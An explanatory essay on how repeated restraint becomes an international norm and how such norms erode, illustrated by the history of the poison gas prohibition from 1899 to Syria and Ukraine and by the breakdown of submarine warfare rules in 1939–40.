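# How repeated restraint becomes an expected norm, and how norms erode

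## What a norm is and how restraint can become one

In the study of international politics, a norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group hold one another to. Several norms about weapons and dangerous research began as restraint, which means not doing something one is able to do and has some reason to do. Governments or scientists held back before any rule required it, others came to rely on this, and eventually anyone who abandoned the restraint was expected to justify doing so. In other cases, restraint never became a norm, or it became one that later eroded.

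A habit and a norm can look the same from outside. Suppose a state has laid no land mines for thirty years because its borders are quiet and it has nowhere to put them. If it mined a frontier, its neighbours might wonder why, but nobody would think it had done wrong, so its restraint is only a habit. Another state with the same record is living under a norm, because its diplomats know that foreign governments, reporters and their own parliament would demand a reason as soon as it laid a mine.

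### From regularity to taboo

Thirty years without mines is a regularity, a pattern of behaviour that recurs whether or not anyone thinks the actor owes it to others. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of a book on social norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives the example of winter coats in Pittsburgh. Everyone there wears one and expects everyone else to, but the expectation doesn't affect anyone's choice because the cold is reason enough to wear a coat.

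A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, when another would have worked as well, such as driving on the right. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis defined it more precisely as one of at least two possible patterns in a coordination game, where anyone who deviates alone from any of these patterns ends up worse off. Conventions therefore need little enforcement. For example, a trader on a stock exchange floor who ignores the hand signals fails to buy the shares.

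A norm includes the belief that people ought to comply. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define it as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". "A given identity" means that a norm may apply only to a particular group, such as European states or geneticists. Norms may also be bad. Slavery rested on norms that slaveholders and many others thought proper. Some norms have far wider agreement than others. The strongest are taboos, which people hold so firmly that they hardly consider the forbidden act an option.

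According to Bicchieri, a rule is a social norm in a population when enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. Each must believe that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think she ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people comply only if they also think that others may punish or reward them. If either expectation disappears, so does the preference to follow the rule. Moral rules differ in this respect, since most people would not kill their relatives even if their neighbours killed theirs. Because a social norm depends on conditional preferences, it can exist even when nobody follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if they believed that others did.

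These expectations matter most when self-interest conflicts with the norm. Bicchieri uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. But a player who accepts a norm of cooperation, and expects the other to keep it, ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and being cheated last. For two such players, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate and the best reply to defection is to defect. The game then has two stable outcomes, and the players' expectations determine which one they reach. Because players cannot tell whether their opponent follows the norm, each has to estimate the chance, cooperate if it is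 high enough, and lower the estimate after a defection. Bicchieri connects this with laboratory experiments in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. In the game, a lone defector free-rides and scores 4. Among states, an army free-rides when it keeps a weapon its rivals have given up.

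Bicchieri offers her account of this estimating as a rational reconstruction, not a description of what goes on in people's heads, and thinks most compliance is automatic. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops fixed preferences. On its account, people complete a familiar pattern, asking in effect what someone like them does in a situation like this, and social sanctions keep the pattern in place. The two accounts suggest different effects of a breach, since one visible defection can end restraint that depends on a running estimate of what others will do, while routine restraint may survive several. Both theories are about individuals, so it is uncertain how well either applies to governments. Governments do deliberate over weapons, which supports Bicchieri's version, but armies also rely on the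 routines of training and doctrine.

### Finding a norm in the record

Researchers who want to know whether norms change behaviour cannot use the behaviour to prove that the norm exists. Bicchieri points out that when people do not do something, researchers can tell whether a prohibition is the reason only from people's beliefs and expectations. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look at what actors say to one another, because standards about what actors ought to do prompt them to justify their actions, and those justifications leave a record. International lawyers similarly look for *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice, before they count the practice as custom.

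Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States explaining, as a movement to ban antipersonnel mines gathered strength in the 1990s, why it felt compelled to keep using them in South Korea. They argue that without a norm, it would have had nothing to explain. When the Biden administration limited American use of the mines in 2022, it again justified an exception for the Korean Peninsula, citing the unique circumstances there and the commitment to defend South Korea, as TRT World reported in *White House announces US to limit use of anti-personnel landmines*.

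This is good evidence that American officials thought an audience they cared about held the standard. It does not show whether the officials held it themselves, and in Korea the norm plainly did not determine what they did.

Attempts to hide behaviour can also be evidence of a norm. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share the catch with anyone they met on the way home. An observer would have seen almost no sharing and no open refusals to share. The evasions make sense only if the Ik still recognised norms of sharing and repayment.

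Denials by states are harder to interpret as evidence of a norm. In October 2026 South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that North Korea had deliberately planted the mines that injured three South Korean soldiers on the southern side of the Demilitarized Zone. Pyongyang told the United Nations Security Council that the South had made the incident up, according to *North Korea's reported mine-laying could be world's largest since 2001* (VOA, 2026). North Korea has never joined the mine ban, so the relevant rule was the 1953 armistice. Its denial is consistent with a norm against laying mines across the line, but equally consistent with a wish to avoid reprisals, and states also hide things to keep an advantage. A government that admits an act and argues that it was justified gives much clearer evidence of a norm.

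Another sign of a norm is that people respond to a violation with blame rather than surprise. Someone who walks without a coat in a Pittsburgh January gets puzzled looks, not disapproval. A person who breaks a norm may also feel guilt, which in Bicchieri's view makes sense only if the expectations he disappointed were legitimate.

All these methods fail for the strongest norms. People take such a norm so much for granted that nobody breaks it, defends it or mentions it, and there would be the same silence if no norm existed. Often the only way to detect one is to wait until somebody breaks it or proposes to. Norms about private conduct pose a different problem. Bicchieri hypothesizes that they last longer than others because nobody sees the breaches, then decay quickly once people learn how widespread the cheating is. If the same holds for weapons, better verification (checking whether others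 comply) would strengthen a norm that most states keep but could destroy one that most of them secretly break.

### Emergence, cascade, internalisation

Finnemore and Sikkink's best-known contribution is a model of how a norm spreads among states. It begins with norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who campaign for a new standard. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined that armies should spare the wounded and those who treat them. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the cause through the first Geneva Convention. Commanders had to accept that captured doctors were no longer spoils of war. Personal gain rarely motivates norm entrepreneurs, and Finnemore and Sikkink attribute their campaigns to empathy, altruism and belief in the idea. Entrepreneurs need an organisation to work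 from, either their own or an existing one such as the United Nations, and they have to rely on persuasion against powerful states. Sometimes they persuade by causing scandal, as the suffragettes did by breaking windows and chaining themselves to fences.

If the entrepreneurs win over a critical mass of states, a norm cascade can follow, in which the other states adopt the norm quickly and often without a campaign at home. The states that moved early press the others with praise, censure and sometimes sanctions, and international organisations and campaign networks join in. The Red Cross committee, for instance, helped governments teach the new rules to their soldiers and publicised violations. Governments give way because they want legitimacy abroad (which affects their legitimacy at home), because they want to belong, and because their leaders like to be well thought of. Finnemore and Sikkink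 admit that this last motive comes from research on individuals and is hard to generalise to states.

Internalisation is the stage at which actors follow a norm without reconsidering it each time. Much of this comes from professions and bureaucracies training new members to treat the norm as part of the job, and the rest comes from repetition. For example, few people now debate whether medical staff should have immunity in war.

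The tipping point comes between a norm's emergence and its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, tentatively, that it rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. They also say that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to tell in advance when it will, so the threshold describes past cascades but is little use for forecasting new ones. Some states also matter more than others. A critical state is one without which the norm would fail to achieve its purpose. For the mine ban, France and Britain, which made mines, mattered more than a country that had none. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree, and the mine ban spread without the United States. A third of all states is a poor threshold, however, where only a handful of actors could do what the norm forbids.

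The model's main numerical example is votes for women. Twenty countries, about a third of those then in existence, adopted women's suffrage in the 82 years between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, an early landmark of the American women's rights movement, and 1930. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country acted without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after that countries did so without it. New Zealand, Australia and Finland acted before the great powers, with Britain and the United States following ten to twenty years later. The figures come from *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997), which studied 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that national politics mattered less, and international links more, as the century went on.

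Some of the contrast depends on the starting year. The later pace is about ten times the earlier one if we count from 1848, but about six times if we count from 1880, when virtually no women could vote in national elections (Teele 2020, *Women & the Vote*). Teele also finds that more than thirty countries had equal voting rights by 1930, which would put the tipping point nearer a half than a third, though the two counts may not use the same list of countries.

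A more serious difficulty is how women got the vote. By Teele's count, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage in 28 per cent of the countries that granted it. In another 44 per cent it came gradually, after some men already had the vote. Teele emphasizes that politicians in these countries supported reform when they faced competition and expected women to vote for their party. Neither route looks much like peer pressure among states. Teele does allow that an international democratic consensus had considerable influence after 1945, so the cascade was real. Still, a rapid rise in adoptions does not by itself show that states were persuaded, because some had suffrage imposed on them.

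Most proposed norms never reach a tipping point. Many suffrage campaigners also ran a powerful campaign against alcohol, which failed. Finnemore and Sikkink cite work suggesting that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise equality before the law, and that clear, specific rules do better than vague ones. These patterns are plausible, but they were drawn from campaigns whose outcomes were already known.

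The model's starting point also fits restraint a little awkwardly. Finnemore and Sikkink say that people with strong views actively build norms. An older philosophical tradition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, focuses more on norms that nobody planned and that grew out of people's dealings with one another. A state that holds back for its own reasons, and then finds that others have come to rely on its restraint, fits that tradition better. Finnemore and Sikkink leave some room for this case when they observe that repeated dealings and changes of procedure can gradually and inadvertently bring states' standards together.

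### What happens after internalisation

The main objection to the model concerns its final stage. In *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019), García Iommi argues that actors go on contesting norms even after internalising them, and that the model is wrong to expect almost automatic compliance at that point. García Iommi defines an internalised norm as one that has formal validity, social recognition and cultural acceptance. This definition covers whether people regard the norm as binding, but not how often they obey it. Much of the continuing argument is about whether an accepted norm covers a particular case, and García Iommi thinks such arguments help a norm to take root. The article also adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or gives way to another.

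The test case is the prohibition of torture. Sikkink, who helped develop the model, has since studied with Schmidt how the United States contested that norm. They note the worry that many Americans no longer regard torture as taboo, but find it less clear that the norm has weakened internationally. The landmine ban, which Finnemore and Sikkink cited as a fast cascade, has now had its first formal withdrawals, by five European states, according to Cho's (2026) VOA Korean report on the year's *Landmine Monitor*.

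The first two stages largely hold up against this criticism. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that many norms fail before the tipping point and that new norms may compete with established ones, but they did not explain how an established norm declines. The third stage needs rewording. A government that breaks a rule while insisting that the rule does not cover its case leaves the standard in place and may even reinforce it. Declaring that the rule no longer binds anybody does more damage to the standard, even if the government never uses force.

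Seven mechanisms recur in the accounts of how practice turns into expectation, and the cases that follow draw on them in very different mixtures.

- A precedent gives everyone a basis for guessing what the same actor will do next time.
- A focal point is a line that parties can settle on without agreement because each expects the others to notice it, which works only if they all see the situation in the same way.
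- Under reciprocity each side holds back for as long as the other does.
- Campaigning gives a practice a bad name and makes governments answer for it.
- Institutions define what counts as a breach and help others to detect it.
- Imitation brings in latecomers who want to resemble the states they admire.
- Habit keeps restraint going after people have stopped thinking about the reasons for it.

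## Poison gas: a prohibition broken, restored and broken again

Most of these mechanisms played some part in the prohibition of poison gas. Unusually, governments agreed on the rule before any of them had the weapon. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates promised not to use projectiles made to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Under the text, which NDU Press (2020) reprints, the promise applied only in wars between states that had made it, and it lapsed once a state that had not made it joined the fighting.

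The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that the delegates wanted some agreements to show for a grand conference and found it easy to renounce a weapon no army yet had. The United States rejected the ban, and one member of its delegation noticed a disposition to "attach odium" to the American view. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), Price takes this as a tentative sign of a norm. He borrows the term "genealogy" from Nietzsche and Foucault to mean a history that traces a moral rule to the accidents and power struggles that produced it, whatever purpose the rule serves now.

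### From Ypres to the Geneva Protocol

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. A cylinder is not a projectile, so Germany could claim to have kept to the letter of the declaration. Germans also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* recounts that the Allies condemned the attack while making their own gas. Eventually both sides fired shells filled with mustard gas and phosgene.

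Some restraint outlasted Ypres. France at first forbade its gunners to fire phosgene or prussic acid. It allowed phosgene when the situation at Verdun looked critical in February 1916, and first fired prussic acid on the Somme that July. The director of the French chemical services said in 1919 that France had held the shells back until Germany fired something equally toxic. Price advises caution with such post-war accounts, but if this one is right, reciprocity was eroding restraint instead of sustaining it, with each breach used to justify a worse one.

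Soldiers came out of the war with different views of gas. Wilfred Owen wrote a famous poem about a gassed man, but the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* thought tanks better embodied the horror of war. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been gassed, later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons, and in 1926 the American Legion called it one of the most humane weapons of the war. Horror at the trenches therefore cannot fully explain why governments banned gas again but did not ban high explosive.

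Feeling against gas grew partly because people who wanted to keep it exaggerated its power. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* describes how chemical manufacturers seeking tariffs, and army gas departments trying to survive in peacetime, spread alarming stories in the United States and Britain. In March 1921 the *New York Times* ran the headline "3 Drops of Poison Kill Any One They Touch", based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service. Opponents of gas repeated the same claims, so for years hardly anyone contradicted them. By 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was complaining that the feeling against gas came from hysteria and propaganda.

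Diplomats then revived the ban almost casually. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons and forbidding it only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban anyway, though he would have settled for less if other delegations had resisted. They accepted the ban because they thought it neither new nor important. The 1899 Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles had already outlawed gas, and the new text did not stop anyone from preparing to use it. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Price and Tannenwald think the interwar agreements would have been unlikely without the Hague declaration. Although the main belligerents had broken that declaration,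 each later ban cited an earlier one as its authority.

The Geneva Protocol forbade all use of poison gas in war, whether from shells or cylinders, but let states keep making and storing it. Most states joined with reservations. They would not be bound towards a state that used gas first and, as Carnegie Council's *The rise and fall and rise of chemical weapons* explains, they did not consider themselves bound in a war with a state outside the protocol. In practice, the protocol banned only first use. The reservations formally weakened the rule but probably made it easier to keep, since a government could promise not to start a gas war without giving up the means to retaliate.

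The United States did not join the Geneva Protocol until 1975. When the Senate debated ratification in the 1920s, Senator David Reed complained that the ban would oblige American soldiers to blow up or bayonet enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed. At that time, a politician could still argue in public that gas was more humane than other weapons.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy was a party to the protocol when it used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Italians argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation, rather than repeating the German argument that gas was no worse than other weapons. Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used gas in China, and other governments ignored the reports.

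Britain responded very differently to reports of gas in the Spanish Civil War. In August 1936 *The Times* reported that government forces had used tear gas and that the insurgents claimed to have gas too. Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn of grave consequences if anyone used gas, even in reprisal. Price concludes that governments held "civilised" states to the norm and cared much less about gas in colonial wars.

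The contrast supports that reading, and so does the language the Italians used. But self-interest would have produced much the same pattern. A gas war in Spain, unlike one in Ethiopia, could have spread to London, and neither the Ethiopians nor the Chinese could retaliate with gas.

### Why gas stayed off the European battlefields

After Italy used gas in Ethiopia, some observers expected it to be used routinely in the next war. Germany murdered people with gas in its camps, but Germany and the Western Allies did not use it against each other in battle. Historians usually attribute this restraint to fear of retaliation, armed forces that were unready to use gas, and a stigma that law and public opinion sustained.

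Each side warned that it would answer gas with gas. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports that Herman Ochsner's 1949 history of German chemical warfare gave fear of Allied gas attacks on Germany as the main reason for Hitler's restraint. This account also explains why Italy and Japan used gas against opponents who had little or none.

Price and Tannenwald make two objections to the explanation that fear of retaliation prevented the use of gas. One is that the United States did not use gas on Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels in the Pacific, although in their view there was no threat of retaliation there and an American general, Alden Waitt, rated gas the most promising weapon for the job. This is not an entirely clean test, because until May 1945 American use of gas in the Pacific might have led Germany to use gas in Europe. That leaves about three months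 in which retaliation was hardly a concern.

Their other objection is stronger. Fear of retaliation did not stop incendiary raids on cities or submarine attacks on merchant ships, so something must have marked gas out as a threshold. Price and Tannenwald say it was the stigma. A defender of deterrence could reply that the threshold only had to be conspicuous. "No gas at all" is an obvious focal point, and two enemies can respect it even if neither finds gas repugnant. But even on that account the treaties mattered, because they made gas a separate category.

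The political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on Germany's lack of readiness. According to Legro (2000), the German army and its chemists had no qualms about gas, but when war began many of the newest agents were not available in a deliverable form. Early victories with conventional weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials then made gas a lower priority, independently of any fear of the Allies. Legro, who also compared gas with submarine warfare and city bombing, attributes such unreadiness to organisational culture, an armed force's settled ideas about how to fight.

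Price answers that the prohibition helped to keep armies unready. Two Germans who wrote about their country's gas plans after the war provide some direct evidence, since they held legal restraints partly responsible for the low priority gas received. Unreadiness also explains restraint better in 1940 than in 1944. By 1944 Germany had had years to prepare, and Price thinks gas could well have been decisive against the Normandy landings. Germany had also lost control of its skies, so its cities were badly exposed to retaliation.

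The three explanations therefore fit different moments. Stigma and military distaste mattered mostly before the war, when they kept gas out of ordinary planning and made its use a political decision. Fear of retaliation best explains the decision the German leadership made. The best candidate for a leader who held back on principle is Franklin Roosevelt, a staunch opponent of gas who died in April 1945.

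### Marshall's proposal

On 29 May 1945, three weeks after Germany surrendered and with American troops dying on Okinawa, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, suggested using gas against Japan to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Stimson's assistant John McCloy. According to McCloy's note of the conversation, Marshall proposed using it, possibly in the form of mustard gas, against the last pockets of resistance to limit American losses. Marshall thought gas no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, said it need not be used on civilians, and recognised that public opinion would have to be dealt with.

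If a taboo puts a weapon beyond consideration, a proposal from an officer as senior as Marshall needs explaining. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, draws on psychological research on protected values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary goods. Most people are outraged if someone offers them money to give up such a value. But when two protected values conflict, as when a surgeon has one organ and two dying patients, people see the choice as tragic and may agonise over it, but are willing to make it. Dolan argues that Marshall faced such a conflict, between an international norm against gas and the duty to spare American soldiers' lives. In these conflicts, a taboo can stop constraining the individual.

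This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on taboos in wartime, since commanders can nearly always argue that a forbidden weapon would save their own troops. But McCloy's note fits Dolan's reading only in part. Marshall's comparison with phosphorus and flamethrowers resembles Germany's 1915 defence of gas, and someone who believes gas is no worse than other weapons faces no tragic choice. The limits Marshall proposed, and the remark about public opinion, suggest that he expected others to feel the stigma more than he did.

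Japan surrendered in August, before the invasion that might have forced a decision about using gas. Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, did not seem to share his aversion to it. Price leaves open whether the United States would have used gas if the island campaign had lasted another year or two.

Germany's restraint probably owed much to fear and shortages, but later generations forgot how close the decision had been and came to treat the restraint as a moral precedent. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it. Nobody present knew why Germany had refrained, only that, in the words of the hearing record, "it did not happen."

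### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in its 1980–1988 war with Iran. Investigators sent by the UN secretary-general confirmed chemical attacks from 1984 onwards, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq's use of gas but imposed no penalty. The Reagan administration, which was helping Iraq, largely played the matter down. Iraq went on to use gas more widely. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands, and that spring Iraqi troops used nerve agents in the offensives that drove the Iranians back. Other changes, including Iraq's growing skill with the weapon, may have contributed to the wider use, but its leaders had good reason to conclude that using gas would bring little punishment.

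Iraq's leaders still did not argue against the norm. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, then said that it supported the general rule but had a right to defend its territory. "You are living on a civilized continent," its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said in July 1988 while defending the attacks. Price and Tannenwald point out that nobody in Baghdad argued, as Senator Reed had, that gas was humane. They take this as evidence that the taboo had grown stronger since the 1920s. That seems right about what governments could say in public, but the stronger taboo did not protect the people of Halabja.

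Iraq fired no gas at the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, though an American intelligence officer had expected a chemical war "probably from the very first hour". Fear of retaliation is a more likely reason than respect for the norm. Three years earlier, the same government had used gas freely on enemies much less able to punish it, and its respect for the norm had hardly grown since.

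### The convention and Syria

The attacks of the 1980s sped up negotiations for a stronger treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It closed the main gaps in the Geneva Protocol by forbidding states to make or keep chemical weapons and by allowing no reservations to its articles. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. Several Arab states stayed out at first, arguing that Israel had kept its suspected nuclear arsenal. They defended their right to possess gas as a deterrent but did not claim that using it was acceptable.

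Syria was one of the last countries that had not joined the convention. By the time President Obama warned its government against using gas, the civil war had killed an estimated 60,000 people, according to the history programme BackStory, without prompting a comparable threat. In August 2013 sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Obama threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Price wrote that year that a taboo stays valid only if someone upholds it when it is violated, and contrasted Obama's response with Reagan's.

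The response worked only partly and for a while. Syria lost most of its sarin, and no sarin attack on the scale of 2013 followed. But from 2014 its helicopters dropped chlorine, which has so many civilian uses that inspectors cannot confiscate it. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun, which suggested that Syria had hidden or rebuilt part of its stock. The United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, after chlorine killed 43 people at Douma, American, British and French forces struck Syrian targets. OPCW investigators have attributed no later attack to the Assad government. The strikes may have helped to end the attacks, but by then the Syrian army had also retaken the suburbs around the capital and had less use for gas.

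OPCW inspectors influenced the argument over blame more than the Syrian government's conduct. They collected samples and interviewed witnesses, but at first they could say only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A joint investigation with the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for the attack at Khan Shaykhun and several chlorine attacks, but Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 OPCW members voted, over Russian objections, to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In January 2023 the OPCW's team blamed the Syrian air force for the Douma attack, almost five years after it took place.

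Syria and Russia denied the attacks throughout or accused rebels of staging them, whereas Iraq had moved from denying that it used gas to arguing that it was necessary. Facing a standing investigator, Syria and Russia disputed the evidence and the investigators' honesty. Such denials implicitly accept that gas is prohibited, but they can still erode the norm if they leave enough governments unsure whom to condemn.

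Enforcement has also remained uneven. War on the Rocks argues that the major powers have treated gas used against British victims as graver than gas used against Sudanese ones. This resembles the old distinction between civilised and colonial wars, although nobody now defends it in those words. In 2025, however, the United States imposed sanctions on Sudan after concluding that its government had used chemical weapons in 2024.

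### Ukraine and public opinion

The latest breaches mostly involve weaker chemicals. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the US State Department determined that Russian forces had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions. Between November 2024 and June 2025, OPCW teams reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front line, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services described Russian use of such chemicals as widespread. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of doing the same.

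Tear gas rarely kills in the open, but soldiers under a cloud of gas cannot tell what is in it, and the gas can drive men out of a trench into shellfire. French troops used tear gas in 1914, months before Germany released chlorine. If armies come to treat irritants as ordinary, they lose the simple rule of "no gas at all" that made the prohibition easy to recognise.

Researchers have only recently tested how ordinary people see that line. In January 2023 Allison and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a choice at random to measure the effect of each. They recruited 1,046 American adults online, using quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. In the scenario, Japan is in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States is considering a strike on an enemy munitions factory. The researchers varied the target country,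 the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated each strike from 1 to 5 and chose the one they preferred from each pair.

Chemical weapons ranked fourth of six in approval, behind cyber, conventional and cluster weapons and ahead of biological and nuclear ones. Compared with an otherwise identical conventional strike, cluster munitions lowered approval by 0.24 points, chemical weapons by 0.73, biological weapons by 0.76 and nuclear weapons by 0.91. Cyber weapons raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The gap between chemical and biological weapons is too small to mean much.

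Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support, and 71 per cent of respondents said casualties were very important to them. Yet going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered support for a strike by only 0.57 points, less than going from conventional weapons to gas. Since 87.6 per cent expected China to respond significantly to a chemical strike and 87.1 per cent expected the same after a conventional one, fear of a counter-attack does not seem to explain the lower support for gas, though the survey did not measure how bad respondents thought the response would be. Respondents may also have taken words like "many" to mean more deaths when the weapon was gas, so some of the apparent stigma may be an assumption about casualties.

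Other surveys differ on how deep the aversion goes. Smetana and colleagues found in 2023 that Americans disliked chemical weapons even more than nuclear ones, while Blair and colleagues concluded in 2022 that many people who say they oppose chemical weapons are insincere. We can't infer from these findings how a cabinet would decide in a war it was losing. The experiment also treated all chemical weapons as one category, and Allison and colleagues accept that the public may see tear gas in a Ukrainian trench quite differently from sarin.

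## Submarines and city bombing: rules that failed in the Second World War

In a declaration published on 3 September 1939, Britain and France renewed their promise not to use gas. They also promised that their aircraft would bomb only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word" and that their submarines would follow rules most naval powers had accepted in 1936. Lord Mottistone read out the text in the House of Lords ten days later, as recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 13 September 1939* (1939). Germany had accepted the same submarine rules and gave similar undertakings on gas and bombing. Both sides in Europe kept the promise about gas throughout the war, but by the end of 1940 they had abandoned the promises about bombing and submarines.

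The submarine rule had definite wording and built on earlier agreements, and most states accepted it, but Germany abandoned most of it within five months. These features therefore don't guarantee that a ban will last, although someone who studied only gas might conclude that they do.

### A rule that submarines could hardly keep

The rule for submarines came from surface warfare. By long custom, a warship could fire without warning on an enemy warship but had to stop and search a merchant ship. It could seize contraband and in some circumstances sink the ship, but only after providing for the crew, whom the law regarded as noncombatants. According to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past attempts to limit weapons, German submarines mostly followed this custom in the first months of the First World War. In November 1914 Britain declared the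 whole North Sea a military area. Germany retaliated in February 1915 by declaring a zone around the British Isles where it would sink merchant ships without warning.

After the First World War, governments restated the old custom and applied it to submarines. The 1922 Washington treaty on submarines and gas, which the ICRC reprints, never took effect, but it required an attacker to put passengers and crew in safety before destroying a merchant ship. Article 22 of the London naval treaty of 1930, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, repeated the rule. Unless a merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search, a warship could not sink it until it had moved everyone aboard, and the ship's papers, to "a place of safety". The ship's own boats counted as safe only if, in the sea and weather at the time, land was close enough or another vessel could pick people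 up.

The submarine rule in the 1930 London treaty had no time limit, although the rest of the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, according to the official *Proces-Verbal* of that year. The signatories copied the rule into this separate protocol and invited other states to join. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties and classes the protocol as still in force. However, the London treaty left out an earlier proposal to prosecute offenders, as a defence lawyer pointed out in the Nuremberg transcript published by Harvard Law School (1946).

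A submarine that obeyed the rule lost most of its advantage. It depended on hiding, and when it surfaced to stop a ship it was slow, lightly armed and easy to damage. It had no room for another ship's crew and too few men to sail a captured vessel to port. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute wrote in 1932 that a submarine was not safe even for its own crew, and that many merchant ships could reasonably risk running from one. The submarine's real threat was the torpedo, but its commander could not lawfully fire one at a merchant ship until he had found somewhere safe for the people aboard, so in mid-ocean he usually had to let the ship go.

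British defences made it even more dangerous for U-boats to obey the rule. The Nuremberg judgment, reproduced by the French history site PHDN, records that the Admiralty armed merchant ships soon after war broke out, put many of them into escorted convoys and told them to radio their position when they sighted a submarine. On 1 October 1939 the Admiralty announced that merchant ships had orders to ram U-boats if possible. These were sensible ways to protect the crews, but the rule protected merchant seamen because they took no part in the fighting, and this was no longer true of a captain with a gun on deck and orders to ram. A U-boat commander looking through a periscope also could not tell whether a particular ship would resist.

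### The collapse at sea

A U-boat sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war. Its captain told his superiors that he had mistaken the ship for an armed merchant cruiser, which was a lawful target. According to the writer Thomas C. Sanger, he scrupulously followed the protocol when he sank two more British merchant ships on the same patrol. Other captains followed only part of it. In a House of Lords debate ten days after the *Athenia* attack, Lord Strabolgi complained that U-boats were leaving seamen in open boats far from land, though he acknowledged that one captain had helped a crew reach safety.

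German orders then removed the protection from one group of ships after another. U-boats could attack merchant ships that sailed in convoy, refused to stop or used their radios on sighting a submarine. From 21 September they could attack any ship, including a neutral one, that sailed the English Channel at night without lights. On 17 October Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered them to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning on the grounds that resistance was to be expected, although the protocol's exception for resistance covered only ships that actually resisted.

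Germany then extended its attacks to neutral shipping. In November it warned neutrals that their ships' safety could no longer be taken for granted in the waters around Britain and France, and in January 1940 it opened several zones to attacks without warning. On 18 January it authorised such attacks near enemy coasts wherever it could pretend that a mine had sunk the ship. It exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet vessels, so German commanders could still restrain their captains when a sinking might offend a powerful neutral.

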